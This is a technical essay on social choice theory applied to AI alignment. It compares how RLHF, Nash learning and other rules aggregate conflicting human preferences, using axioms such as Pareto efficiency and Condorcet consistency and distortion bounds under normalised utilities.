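# Distortion and proportional representation as tests of preference aggregation, compared with Pareto efficiency and Condorcet consistency

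## How do conflicting preferences become one reward or one policy?

Preference aggregation is the problem of turning many people's preferences over a set of options into one collective choice. Social choice theory, which studies this problem, has mostly judged voting rules by axioms. These are properties that a rule has or lacks, such as never choosing an option when everyone prefers the same alternative. Computational social choice, a younger field between economics and computer science, adds numerical tests. Distortion measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it uses comparisons between options, which don't show how strongly people feel. Proportionality axioms set the minimum a group must receive, given its size.

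Both tests now matter outside elections, because developers train a single language model on the judgements of people who disagree. If evaluators differed only by mistake, pooling their answers would be ordinary statistics. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that when evaluators really disagree, fitting one reward to their answers aggregates their preferences, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the broader claim that every objective for learning from preferences implies some collective decision rule.

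### Profiles, utilities and lotteries

Start with m alternatives. In an election these are the candidates; for a language model they are candidate responses to one fixed prompt. Each person ranks them, and the list of everybody's rankings is the profile. One small profile will serve as the example throughout. A hundred evaluators rank three responses, A, B and C:

- 51 evaluators rank A over B over C.
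- 49 evaluators rank B over C over A.

Of a hundred people, a bare majority ranks A first, and everyone else ranks it last. Nobody ranks B below second, and all hundred prefer B to C.

A ranking shows the order of a person's preferences but not their strength. Measuring welfare also requires utilities, which are numbers for how good each alternative is for each person. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) let each utility lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and define an alternative's average utility as its mean over the population. The profile above is compatible with many different utilities, because the 51 might care intensely about getting A or hardly at all.

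The collective choice can be a single alternative or a lottery, which is a probability distribution over alternatives. Lotteries are natural here, though they look odd in elections, because a language model's policy (its rule for responding) is already a lottery over responses. A lottery with 51% on A and 49% on B describes a model that gives response A about half the time when it receives the same prompt repeatedly.

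Developers rarely collect full rankings. They show an evaluator two responses and ask which is better. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, list other differences from an election: there are endless possible responses, each evaluator compares only a few of them, and the process has to score responses that no evaluator has read. The theory avoids most of these differences by assuming one prompt, a finite set of responses and unlimited data. The data then form a table that gives, for each pair of responses, the share of people P(x ≻ y) who prefer x to y. In the example, P(A ≻ B) = 0.51, P(A ≻ C) = 0.51 and P(B ≻ C) = 1.

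Real choices are also noisy, and the standard description of the noise is the Bradley-Terry model. A person with utilities u prefers x to y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)).

The inverse temperature β sets how reliably choices follow utility. With β = 5, someone whose utilities for x and y differ by 0.2 picks the better one 73% of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by the maximum of 1 does so more than 99% of the time. If the utilities are equal, each option is chosen with probability 1/2 for any β. Evaluators in the running example always choose the option they rank higher, which is the limit of very large β.

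### Five rules on one profile

A voting rule maps a profile to an alternative or a lottery. Five of them recur in this literature.

| Rule | How it works | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Choose the alternative with the most first places | A (51 first places; B has 49) |
| Borda | Give m − 1 points for a first place, m − 2 for a second, and so on down to 0; choose the highest total | B (149 points; A has 102, C has 49) |
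| Copeland | Hold a majority vote on every pair; choose the alternative that wins the most | A (two wins; B has one, C none) |
| Maximal lotteries | Choose a lottery that no other lottery beats by majority margin in expectation | A with certainty |
| Random dictatorship | Draw one person at random and return that person's favourite | A with probability 51%, B with 49% |

Each person's ballot gives an alternative one Borda point for every rival ranked below it, so Borda points count pairwise wins. B's 149 points out of a possible 200 mean that B wins 74.5% of comparisons against a randomly drawn rival, while A wins 51% and C wins 24.5%. Borda scores can therefore be computed from the pairwise shares alone.

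Copeland and maximal lotteries also need only those shares. Both return A because it is a Condorcet winner, meaning that for each other alternative, a majority prefers A to it. Here both majorities are only 51 to 49. Maximal lotteries differ from Copeland when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose three people have the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, and the maximal lottery picks each alternative with probability 1/3.

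Random dictatorship requires everybody's first choice, which pairwise shares do not always reveal. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore concludes that no method restricted to pairwise shares can implement the rule on every profile.

### From comparisons to a reward, and from the reward to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has no explicit voting step. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) places it within post-training, the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Developers first teach the model to follow instructions, then tune it to human preferences, and increasingly also train it on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF belongs to the preference step, and according to Lambert, most preference tuning still uses Bradley-Terry models.

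The first stage fits a reward. Developers take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number r(y) for a response y to the prompt, and train it on the comparisons. For every pair in which an evaluator chose y over z, the training loss is

−log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the other one's. Only differences count: adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

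Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities. RLHF fits one such model to everybody's pooled answers, as if they all came from the same noisy individual, whom Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user". When people disagree, there may be no individual whose choices would match the pooled answers, and the fit returns the closest Bradley-Terry model.

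In the second stage reinforcement learning changes the policy so that it earns a high reward. Developers don't let it move freely, because the learned reward is only a proxy for what people want and a policy can find responses that score well and are bad. So they charge it for moving away from the reference policy π₀, the model before preference training. The objective is to maximise

(average reward of π) − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀),

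where the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies coincide and grows as π puts weight where π₀ put little. If nothing else restricts the policy, the best one has a simple form: π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ). Each response keeps its old probability, scaled up or down by its reward. As λ shrinks towards zero, all the weight moves to the response with the highest reward, and "unconstrained RLHF" means this limit. Gölz and colleagues replace the charge by a hard cap on the divergence and show that the two formulations are equivalent. They also find that direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, gives the same policy as RLHF in their setting, so the results below cover it too.

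### Why the fitted reward ranks by Borda score

Suppose every response may have whatever reward fits best, independently of the others, and the data are unlimited. Let the two responses in each comparison come independently from some distribution D. The expected loss is then the average of −log σ(r(y) − r(z)) over pairs from D, weighted by the share P(y ≻ z) who would choose y. At the minimum its derivative with respect to each r(y) must vanish. Working that out, as Halpern and colleagues do, leaves one equation per response:

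average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z).

The right side is y's actual win rate against a random rival, which is its Borda score. The left side is the win rate that the fitted model predicts. If we replace r(y) on the left with a variable t, the average of σ(t − r(z)) rises strictly with t and is the same function of t for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. So the fitted reward ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does, and unconstrained RLHF returns the Borda winner.

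Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to a 1929 article by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on rating players from tournament results. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF and proved it for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects an evaluator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes who the evaluator is and, when a developer mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harm, which instruction the evaluator was following.

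If all three responses in the running example are equally common in the data, fixing A's reward at 0 gives B a reward of about 0.71 and C about −0.80. These rewards imply that a random evaluator prefers B to A with probability 67%, but only 49 of the 100 evaluators do. The fit matches each response's average win rate but gets the probability for every pair wrong. No single scale of quality can match all three pairs, because if B always beats C and A narrowly beats B, A must beat C nearly every time, and it does so only 51% of the time. Minimizing the loss therefore gives A a lower reward than B, even though a narrow majority prefers A.

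How closely the policy follows the reward depends on λ. If the reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, then at λ = 1 the policy returns B 58% of the time, A 29% and C 13%. At λ = 0.1, the same modest gap in reward leads it to return B more than 99.9% of the time.

The result also depends on which responses developers show evaluators. A response's Borda score is its win rate against rivals from D, so it depends on D. In the example, B has the highest Borda score only because it beats C by such a wide margin. If C makes up less than 2% of the sampled responses, A scores higher than B and RLHF returns A, even though no one's preferences have changed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward is an implicit comparison with the responses in the training data.

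How developers process the labels matters just as much. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several answers per pair and keep only the majority verdict, treating the rest as noise. A response's win rate is then the fraction of majority contests it wins, and the same Bradley-Terry fit ranks by Copeland instead of Borda. A response that never loses would get an infinite reward, so the fit needs a small penalty on large rewards, which Siththaranjan and colleagues include in their proof. In the running example, keeping only the majority verdicts changes unconstrained RLHF's choice from B to A.

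This is exact only for an unrestricted reward. In practice, a reward model scores every response with the same parameters, so raising one score shifts others. The Borda ranking then only approximates the model's ranking, and how closely is unknown. It still seems the right first description of what training on this loss optimizes for.

### Nash learning as maximal lotteries

Munos and colleagues proposed to drop the reward. Their method, Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), trains a preference model that takes two responses together and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Since nothing forces these probabilities onto one scale, the model can represent a profile like the running example, or a cycle, without error. Training then looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

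maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response from π to a response from π′. In practice the policy trains against opponents built from its own versions, and developers can keep it close to the reference policy with the same divergence charge as in RLHF.

Without that charge the solution is a maximal lottery, and the proof is short. Define the majority margin M(x, y) = P(x ≻ y) − P(y ≻ x). The two shares add up to 1 (counting indifferent people as half for each side), so P(x ≻ y) = ½ + ½M(x, y). Averaging over the responses of two policies gives

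P(π ≻ π′) = ½ + ½ · (expected margin of π over π′).

A policy that maximises its worst-case chance of winning therefore maximises its worst-case margin. No policy can guarantee a margin above zero, because the opponent can copy it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees a margin of at least zero. Such a policy is by definition a maximal lottery, since it never loses in expectation to any other policy.

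In the example, always returning A is the only solution, because any policy that sometimes returns B or C loses narrowly to it. This result depends on a margin of two evaluators. If two of the 51 had the other group's ranking, B would beat both A and C by majority and Nash learning would always return B. Kim and colleagues criticize both RLHF and Nash learning for this sensitivity. In their example, two responses split the population almost evenly, and both methods put all the weight on the one slightly ahead.

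*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training algorithms produce the outcomes the theory predicts. Its preference profile has the same structure as the running example. Asked for a favourite colour, three of five people rank blue over red over green, and two rank red over green over blue. Borda gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, while blue is the Condorcet winner. The researchers generated 2,048 comparisons from this population and used them to train copies of the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The model trained by reinforcement learning on a Bradley-Terry reward (RLHF) almost always answered red, while the one trained with a self-play method of the Nash family almost always answered blue. When the researchers removed green from the options, the RLHF model switched to blue. On a three-way cycle, the self-play model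 gave each colour about a third of the time, and the RLHF model settled on one colour, which was green in that run. The experiment used a single prompt and one-word answers from invented people, which are close to ideal conditions for the theory, so it mostly confirms that the algorithms reach the predicted outcomes in a simple case.

The same hundred people, with the same preferences, can thus get B from unconstrained RLHF, A from unconstrained Nash learning, or a nearly even mixture of the two from random dictatorship. Each output follows from applying its rule correctly, so choosing between the outputs requires a test from outside the rules.

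## What do Pareto efficiency, anonymity and Condorcet consistency leave undecided?

Social choice theorists usually begin with properties that look hard to refuse. The most familiar are:

- Pareto efficiency, or unanimity: if every person prefers x to y, the rule gives y probability zero.
- Anonymity: if people exchange ballots among themselves, the outcome doesn't change.
- Condorcet consistency: if the profile has a Condorcet winner, the rule returns it with certainty.

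A reward model scores every response instead of choosing one, so the axioms apply to the ranking its scores produce. Pareto efficiency requires x to score above y whenever everyone prefers x to y, and Condorcet consistency requires the Condorcet winner to score highest. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) use a stricter condition, pairwise majority consistency. If some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule must output that ranking.

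In the running example everyone prefers B to C, so Pareto efficiency rules out C. But evaluators disagree about whether A or B is better, so Pareto efficiency allows always returning A, always returning B, or any lottery between them.

Anonymity does not rule out any alternative. It only forbids giving one person's ballot more weight than another's, so even a rule that always returned C would satisfy it. A reward model can violate anonymity when one evaluator labels ten times as many pairs as another, and so has ten times the influence on the fit.

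Condorcet consistency requires choosing A. Since everyone prefers B to C, pairwise majority consistency requires the full ranking A over B over C, but RLHF fits a reward that ranks B first.

All five rules from the previous section are anonymous and Pareto efficient, but only Copeland and maximal lotteries are Condorcet consistent. Plurality happens to return A here, but it can fail to choose a Condorcet winner. If 40 people rank A over B over C, 25 rank B over C over A, and 35 rank C over B over A, majorities prefer B to both A and C, but plurality still returns A.

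### Unanimity and cycles

Pareto efficiency has so little effect because unanimity is rare. If each of a hundred evaluators independently preferred B to C with probability 95%, they would all agree only about 0.6% of the time. A single evaluator who preferred C would make C admissible again. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) concede that unanimity is rare among large groups of raters. They instead treat written principles as the voters, as in Constitutional AI, a method that judges responses against a list of principles. If the three voters are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, unanimous comparisons should be fairly common. Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom for human raters too, arguing that a method that reverses a unanimous preference ignores the strongest signal of agreement the data could contain.

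The three-way cycle also arises when three equal groups hold the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. Two thirds of the people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Pareto efficiency excludes no alternative because no pair is ranked unanimously, and Condorcet consistency doesn't constrain the choice because there is no Condorcet winner. Anonymity again excludes nothing. A rule can therefore satisfy all three axioms and always choose A here, even though two thirds of the people prefer C to A.

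*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) objects that any fixed choice would arbitrarily favour one of three equally represented groups, and recommends the uniform lottery that maximal lotteries return. The objection seems right, but it rests on a further axiom, neutrality, which requires a rule to ignore the names of the alternatives. Renaming A as B, B as C, and C as A turns each group's ranking into another group's, so the profile still contains the same rankings in the same numbers. Anonymity then requires the lottery to stay the same, while neutrality requires the probabilities to move with the names. Both can hold only if each alternative has probability 1/3.

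Cycles may be common when there are many responses. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a proof that even with only three labellers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Any such probability depends on a model of how people's preferences vary, and a cycle somewhere among the responses needn't matter much. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) distinguishes whether a cycle exists from whether one response beats all the others. If no response does, there must be a cycle, because you can always move from one response to another that beats it, and with finitely many responses you eventually return to one you have already visited. But a cycle can also exist when there is a winner, since one response can beat three others that form a cycle among themselves. Condorcet consistency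 still settles the winner in that case, but pairwise majority consistency no longer applies.

### What Condorcet consistency does separate

The classical axioms can therefore distinguish some of the rules used in alignment. Condorcet consistency separates Borda from maximal lotteries, and so separates standard RLHF from Nash learning, at least without a divergence penalty. In the running example, Borda does not choose A, although A is the Condorcet winner and the only maximal lottery. The argument that A is the only maximal lottery applies to any Condorcet winner.

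Theorists can also add axioms until few rules remain. Population consistency requires that a lottery maximal for each of two groups remain maximal when the groups merge. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only rule returning lotteries that satisfies a pair of consistency axioms. Robustness to clones is another candidate axiom. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and that adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards a Bradley-Terry fit gives to all the others. Exact copies have no such effect on maximal lotteries, though near-copies can still shift them.

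A policy trained with the divergence penalty keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy could produce. In the earlier calculation with λ = 1, the model returned C 13% of the time although everyone prefers B. Taken literally, Pareto efficiency fails for any such policy. A natural repair is to compare how much training changed each response's probability. In that calculation, B's probability rose by a factor of about 1.7 and C's fell to 0.4 of its old value, which is the right order. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* reports that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of maximal lotteries, but that Borda still fails key axioms with it. It concludes that developers should prefer Nash-type algorithms.

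Failing Condorcet consistency counts less clearly against Borda than that recommendation suggests. Like Nash learning, the axiom is sensitive to tiny changes in a close vote. Hollender and Kraiczy describe majority consistency as a discontinuous requirement and doubt that it is always desirable, since many applications would call for something in between. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with a narrow majority behind them. B is broadly acceptable because nobody ranks it last. The usual complaint is that this tendency also rewards bland responses.

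### How training can reverse a unanimous preference

Pareto efficiency is close to trivial for ordinary voting rules. A Bradley-Terry fit also satisfies it, as long as each response can receive any reward, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. Real reward models can't assign rewards this freely because their scores all depend on the same parameters, and Ge and colleagues showed that this constraint can be enough to violate Pareto efficiency.

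They study the simplest case, in which a fixed list of numbers, called features, describes each response and the reward is a weighted sum of those features. This corresponds to freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer. Each evaluator's preferences also come from a weighted sum of the features, with weights specific to that evaluator, so the reward model could represent any one evaluator perfectly.

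The following instance, built like theirs, has six responses and two features. Two thirds of the evaluators have weights (1, 2), and one third have weights (−1, 0). The last column gives the linear reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss when all pairs appear equally often.

| Response | Features | Value to the two thirds | Value to the one third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.94 |
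| X′ | (1.9, 1) | 3.9 | −1.9 | 0.90 |
| Y | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| Y′ | (0.9, 1) | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.50 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z′ | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

The fitted reward violates Pareto efficiency because it ranks Z above Z′ even though everyone prefers Z′. This happens with complete, noiseless data and successful optimisation. The reward also violates pairwise majority consistency, since the ranking shared by two thirds of people agrees with the majority on every pair and the reward produces a different ranking.

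Six responses make fifteen pairs, and on fourteen of them the evaluators split two to one. In twelve of those pairs the responses lie far apart, so a small change in the weights noticeably changes the predicted shares. These twelve pairs largely determine the fit, which puts a weight of about 0.39 on the first feature and 0.15 on the second. Z and Z′ are nearly identical, so ranking them in the wrong order gives a loss of only 0.71, compared with 0.69 if they were tied. Ranking Z′ higher would require more weight on the second feature than on the first, which would increase the loss on the other pairs by more than it reduced the loss on this one.

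The example depends on disagreement among evaluators. If they all had the same weights, training could bring the loss towards zero by enlarging the model's weights indefinitely, but only if the model ordered every pair correctly. When evaluators disagree, large reward gaps are penalised because some evaluators always contradict them. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the result to a finite budget. Common comparisons, and comparisons between very different responses, have the most influence on how training allocates it. They also show that explicitly capping the size of the weights produces the same failure with a single evaluator, even though the capped model could represent that evaluator's preferences exactly.

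Ge and colleagues prove that the failure extends beyond the Bradley-Terry loss to every strictly convex loss and every nondecreasing convex loss, provided some reward gap gives a lower loss than a tie. For each of these losses, there is a set of responses and evaluators on which the best linear reward violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency.

### Would a richer reward model help?

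Hollender and Kraiczy show that the failure persists when the reward is a polynomial in the features, for every fixed degree. With only two features and three voters, they construct a set of responses on which the best polynomial of degree d reverses a unanimous preference. The construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree ten. They place most of the responses so as to leave no freedom in choosing a polynomial of that degree, then put a near-copy beside one of them, much as Z′ lies beside Z.

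They prove a similar result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, whose width is fixed at any number from two up, when the parameters have a suitable finite bound. They conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

These theorems show that no fixed amount of capacity guarantees the axiom on every dataset, but they don't estimate how often a large reward model reverses unanimous preferences on ordinary data. The examples depend on carefully placed near-duplicates whose order may hardly matter to anyone. The analysis also holds the features fixed, although developers often train them together with the final layer, as Halpern and colleagues note. I don't think the results are a reason to expect frequent reversals, but they do mean that an axiom proved for an aggregation rule may fail for the trained model that approximates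 it.

### Ways to restore the axioms

Ge and colleagues first tried replacing the individual labels on each pair with the majority verdict. Xiao and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted reward, the resulting Copeland ranking satisfies Pareto efficiency and all the majority conditions. With a linear reward, the replacement restores only pairwise majority consistency, and only when a linear reward can express the majority's ranking. Pareto efficiency still fails, and Ge and colleagues show that it must fail for every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority. When no linear reward can express the majority's ranking, the rule has to reverse some majority preference. A majority's direction is the same whether 51% of people hold the preference or all of them do, so whichever preference the rule reverses, that preference is unanimous in some profile with the same majority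 directions.

The proposed rule considers only rankings that a linear reward can express and that respect every unanimous preference. It fills the positions from the top, choosing from the responses that can still go in each position the one with the highest Copeland score. The resulting ranking satisfies Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency, and a developer can compute it by solving a series of small linear programs. The rule requires giving up ordinary loss minimisation and assuming that a linear reward can express each evaluator's ranking.

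Hollender and Kraiczy keep the loss but change the data. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and every pair of responses is the same distance apart, no kind of comparison dominates the fit, and the best linear reward satisfies Pareto efficiency, even for pairs that were never in the data. Covering the directions evenly is not enough if the distances vary. Rescaling during training easily equalises the distances, but even coverage may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. Pairwise majority consistency can fail even when both conditions hold.

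*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead measures how far a linear reward is from satisfying the axioms. Its method adds an adjustable bonus or penalty, called slack, to each response's linear reward and looks for the smallest total slack that makes the axioms hold. Consider three responses with a single feature whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them only in ascending or descending order, two of the six possible rankings. Placing the middle response first takes a bonus of slightly more than 1. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. A Condorcet winner still ranks first, because no cycle can pass through a response that nothing beats.

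The total slack depends on the margin by which the axioms must hold. If that margin shrinks in proportion to 1/m² as the number m of responses grows, the total stays below a constant, and some profiles need that much. Slack is assigned to particular responses, so it can't be used to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second method that also penalises mistakes made by the linear part alone. On a deliberation dataset with labels from individual annotators, the resulting linear reward had only 16% fewer axiom violations than a linear Bradley-Terry fit.

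### When is RLHF Condorcet consistent?

Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice if it violates so many of the axioms. Their answer is based on how developers collect labels. They assume that exactly one evaluator labels each pair of responses, because a second label would double the cost. That label is then the majority verdict on its pair, so an unrestricted reward again ranks by Copeland score. RLHF puts a response first if it beats all the others in the labels, and if the labels fit a single ranking, RLHF recovers that ranking.

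The weak point is the phrase "in the labels". Apply the assumption to the running example, with a different randomly drawn evaluator for each of the three pairs. B always beats C. A beats B with probability 51%, and independently beats C with probability 51%. The possible results are:

- A beats both rivals (26%), and RLHF ranks A first;
- B beats A (49%), and RLHF ranks B first;
- A beats B but loses to C (25%), the labels form a cycle, and all three rewards are equal.

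RLHF is always consistent with the labels, but it ranks the population's Condorcet winner first only about a quarter of the time. If one evaluator labels all three pairs, the reward reproduces that person's ranking, so A comes first with probability 51% and B with 49%. This is random dictatorship, and the dictator is drawn when the developer assigns the prompt. This case is plausible because in the OpenAI procedure that Xiao and colleagues quote, each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt.

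A reward model also learns from many prompts at once. If a thousand prompts raise much the same disagreement, a model with shared parameters can pool their labels, even though each pair of responses has only one. The pooled labels then show the 51% and 49% shares again, which brings back the Borda ranking. The theorem doesn't settle the empirical question of how much pooling happens in a large reward model, because it lets each response's reward vary independently. The labelling assumption is realistic, but it doesn't guarantee Condorcet consistency with respect to the population, which is presumably what people want from the axiom.

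Under the same assumption, RLHF also violates Pareto efficiency. The violation is fairly trivial, because with one label per pair every label counts as unanimous, and no reward function can match all three labels when they form a cycle.

### Intensity and the size of a minority

None of the axioms depends on how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the 51 evaluators give A, B and C utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0, while the 49 give them 0, 1 and 0.1. The average utility of A is 0.51 and that of B is about 0.95. Now lower the first group's utility for B to 0.1, and the second group's to 0.2. A still averages 0.51, but B falls to about 0.15. Every ranking is the same in both cases. Pareto efficiency therefore permits either A or B in both, and Condorcet consistency requires A in both, even though B's average utility is almost twice A's in the first.

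A group's shared preference constrains the outcome only if the group is a majority, under Condorcet consistency, or includes everyone, under Pareto efficiency. Anonymity ensures that each of the 49 evaluators counts as much as anyone else, but it sets no minimum for what they receive as a group. If the 49 shrank to a single person, the axioms would still require choosing A with certainty, even though everyone outside the majority ranks it last. Random dictatorship does respond to the group's size, choosing B 49% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second. However, giving B any probability violates Condorcet consistency in both cases.

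## How much average utility can a voting rule lose when it sees only rankings?

A rule that sees only rankings can't always return the alternative with the highest average utility, and distortion measures how much it can lose. Fix a profile and an output, which may be a single alternative or a lottery. The output's distortion on that profile is the largest value, over all utilities that fit the rankings, of

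(average utility of the best alternative) / (average utility of the output).

A rule's distortion is the largest ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule delivers, across all profiles with m alternatives and any number of people. A rule with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best achievable average utility.

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, introduced distortion with software agents in mind. These agents usually assign an exact utility to every candidate, but an election uses only the order. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, contrasted this approach with the axiomatic tradition. They argued that axioms seem necessary as long as there is no concrete measure of how good an alternative is, and that most of economics assumes utilities,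 which would provide one.

### Why utilities need a common scale

If utilities can be anything, distortion is a useless measure. One person might value their favourite a million times more than everyone else together values anything, and the rankings wouldn't reveal who that person is. An output that gives probability p to somebody's favourite can therefore have a distortion of 1/p, so a deterministic rule has infinite distortion whenever two people have different favourites. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) notes that, with many voters, the best randomised rule picks an alternative uniformly at random. In the running example, the best lottery would give A and B equal probability, even if the groups were 99 and 1 instead of 51 and 49.

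Limiting utilities to the interval from 0 to 1, as Gölz and colleagues do, doesn't help when rankings are exact. Dividing everyone's utilities by a large number brings them into the interval and leaves the ratio unchanged. (Their evaluators make noisy choices, which is why the limit is enough for them.) The classical literature instead puts each person on a fixed scale, usually one of these two:

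- Unit-range: each person's highest utility is 1 and lowest is 0.
- Unit-sum: each person's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1.

*Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah, 2023) gives two reasons for normalising utilities. Normalising treats people alike by putting them on the same scale, and it makes finite guarantees possible.

### Scoring the running example

With unit-range utilities, the 51 people who rank A first give A 1 and C 0, and they give B an average of x, which is between 0 and 1. The other 49 give B 1 and A 0. A's total utility is therefore 51, B's is 49 + 51x, and C's is at most 49.

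If the rule returns A, the worst case is x = 1, where the 51 A supporters like B as much as A. B then totals 100 and A totals 51, so the distortion is 100/51, or about 1.96. If the rule returns B, the worst case is x = 0, where A totals 51 and B totals 49, so the distortion is about 1.04. Random dictatorship has an expected total of 0.51 · 51 + 0.49 · (49 + 51x). Its worst case is also x = 1, where the distortion is 100/75.01, or about 1.33.

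By this test the Borda winner, B, is much safer than the Condorcet winner, A. Returning A can lose almost half of the achievable utility, while returning B never loses more than 4%. B is the better response unless the 51 value it, on average, at less than 2/51 ≈ 0.04 of the way from their worst response to their best.

That verdict depends on the normalisation. Under unit-sum, a person who is indifferent between all three responses gives each 1/3. In the worst case for A, the 51 are now indifferent and the 49 care only about B, so A totals 17 and B totals 66. In the worst case for B, the 49 are indifferent and the 51 care only about A, so B totals about 16.3 and A about 67.3.

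| Output | Distortion, unit-range | Distortion, unit-sum |
|---|---|---|
| A (Copeland, maximal lotteries, plurality) | 1.96 | 3.88 |
| B (Borda) | 1.04 | 4.12 |
| Random dictatorship | 1.33 | 1.61 |
| Best possible lottery | 1.04 (7% A, 93% B) | 1.60 (50.5% A, 49.5% B) |

Under unit-sum, A is slightly better than B, and random dictatorship is nearly optimal. The reversal comes from the 49 people who rank A last. Unit-range assumes they lose a full unit when the model returns A instead of B. Unit-sum allows them to be nearly indifferent, in which case only the 51 to 49 majority separates A from B. Both versions rule out C, whose distortion is infinite because everyone could value it at zero.

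### Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule can lose everything

A low score on one profile says little about a rule's worst case. Consider four alternatives and three equal groups:

- Y₁ over X over Y₂ over Y₃
- Y₂ over X over Y₃ over Y₁
- Y₃ over X over Y₁ over Y₂

Everyone ranks X second, and a third of the people rank each of Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃ first. Two thirds therefore prefer X to each of the others, so X is the Condorcet winner. X also has the highest Borda score, with 2 points per person against an average of 4/3 for each of the others. If everyone values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, X has an average utility of 0, while each of the others has 1/3.

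Borda returns X with certainty, as does every Condorcet-consistent rule, including Copeland and maximal lotteries, so all of these rules have infinite distortion. These utilities satisfy both unit-sum and unit-range, so switching between the two doesn't make the distortion finite. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), in *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, a survey of the field's first fifteen years, credit the result for Borda to Procaccia and Rosenschein's original paper.

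Plurality has bounded distortion because its winner is always somebody's favourite. With m alternatives, the winner gets at least 1/m of the first-place votes. Under unit-sum, each person who ranks the winner first values it at 1/m or more. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², and since no alternative can average more than 1, the distortion is at most m². Caragiannis and Procaccia proved this bound in 2011. Under unit-range, a favourite is worth 1 instead of 1/m, so the same argument gives a bound of m.

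Under unit-sum utilities, every deterministic rule has distortion at least on the order of m². Anshelevich and colleagues sketch the reason. Let m − 2 alternatives share the first places equally, and let the other two, a and b, each take half of the second places. If a rule picks a or b, everyone might value only their favourite, and the distortion is infinite. If it picks any other alternative, the people who rank that alternative first might value all alternatives equally, and everyone else might value it at 0. Its average utility is then 1/(m(m − 2)). But half the population ranks a second and might value it at 1/2, for an average of about 1/4, so the distortion is about m²/4.

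### What randomisation buys

Picking an alternative uniformly at random, ignoring the ballots, has a distortion of m. Each person's utilities add up to 1, so a random alternative gives each person 1/m on average, and the best alternative gives them at most 1. For large m, this is a better guarantee than plurality's m². It is also better than that of random dictatorship, which has a distortion of order m√m under unit-sum utilities, according to Gkatzelis and colleagues.

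Boutilier and colleagues improved on it by combining blind choice with the ballots. Their harmonic rule gives an alternative 1/ℓ points each time a voter ranks it in position ℓ. With probability 1/2, the rule chooses uniformly at random; otherwise it chooses each alternative with probability proportional to its points. This works because the points a voter gives an alternative are an upper limit on that voter's utility for it. Under unit-sum, nobody can value their ℓ-th choice at more than 1/ℓ, since the ℓ − 1 alternatives above it are worth at least as much.

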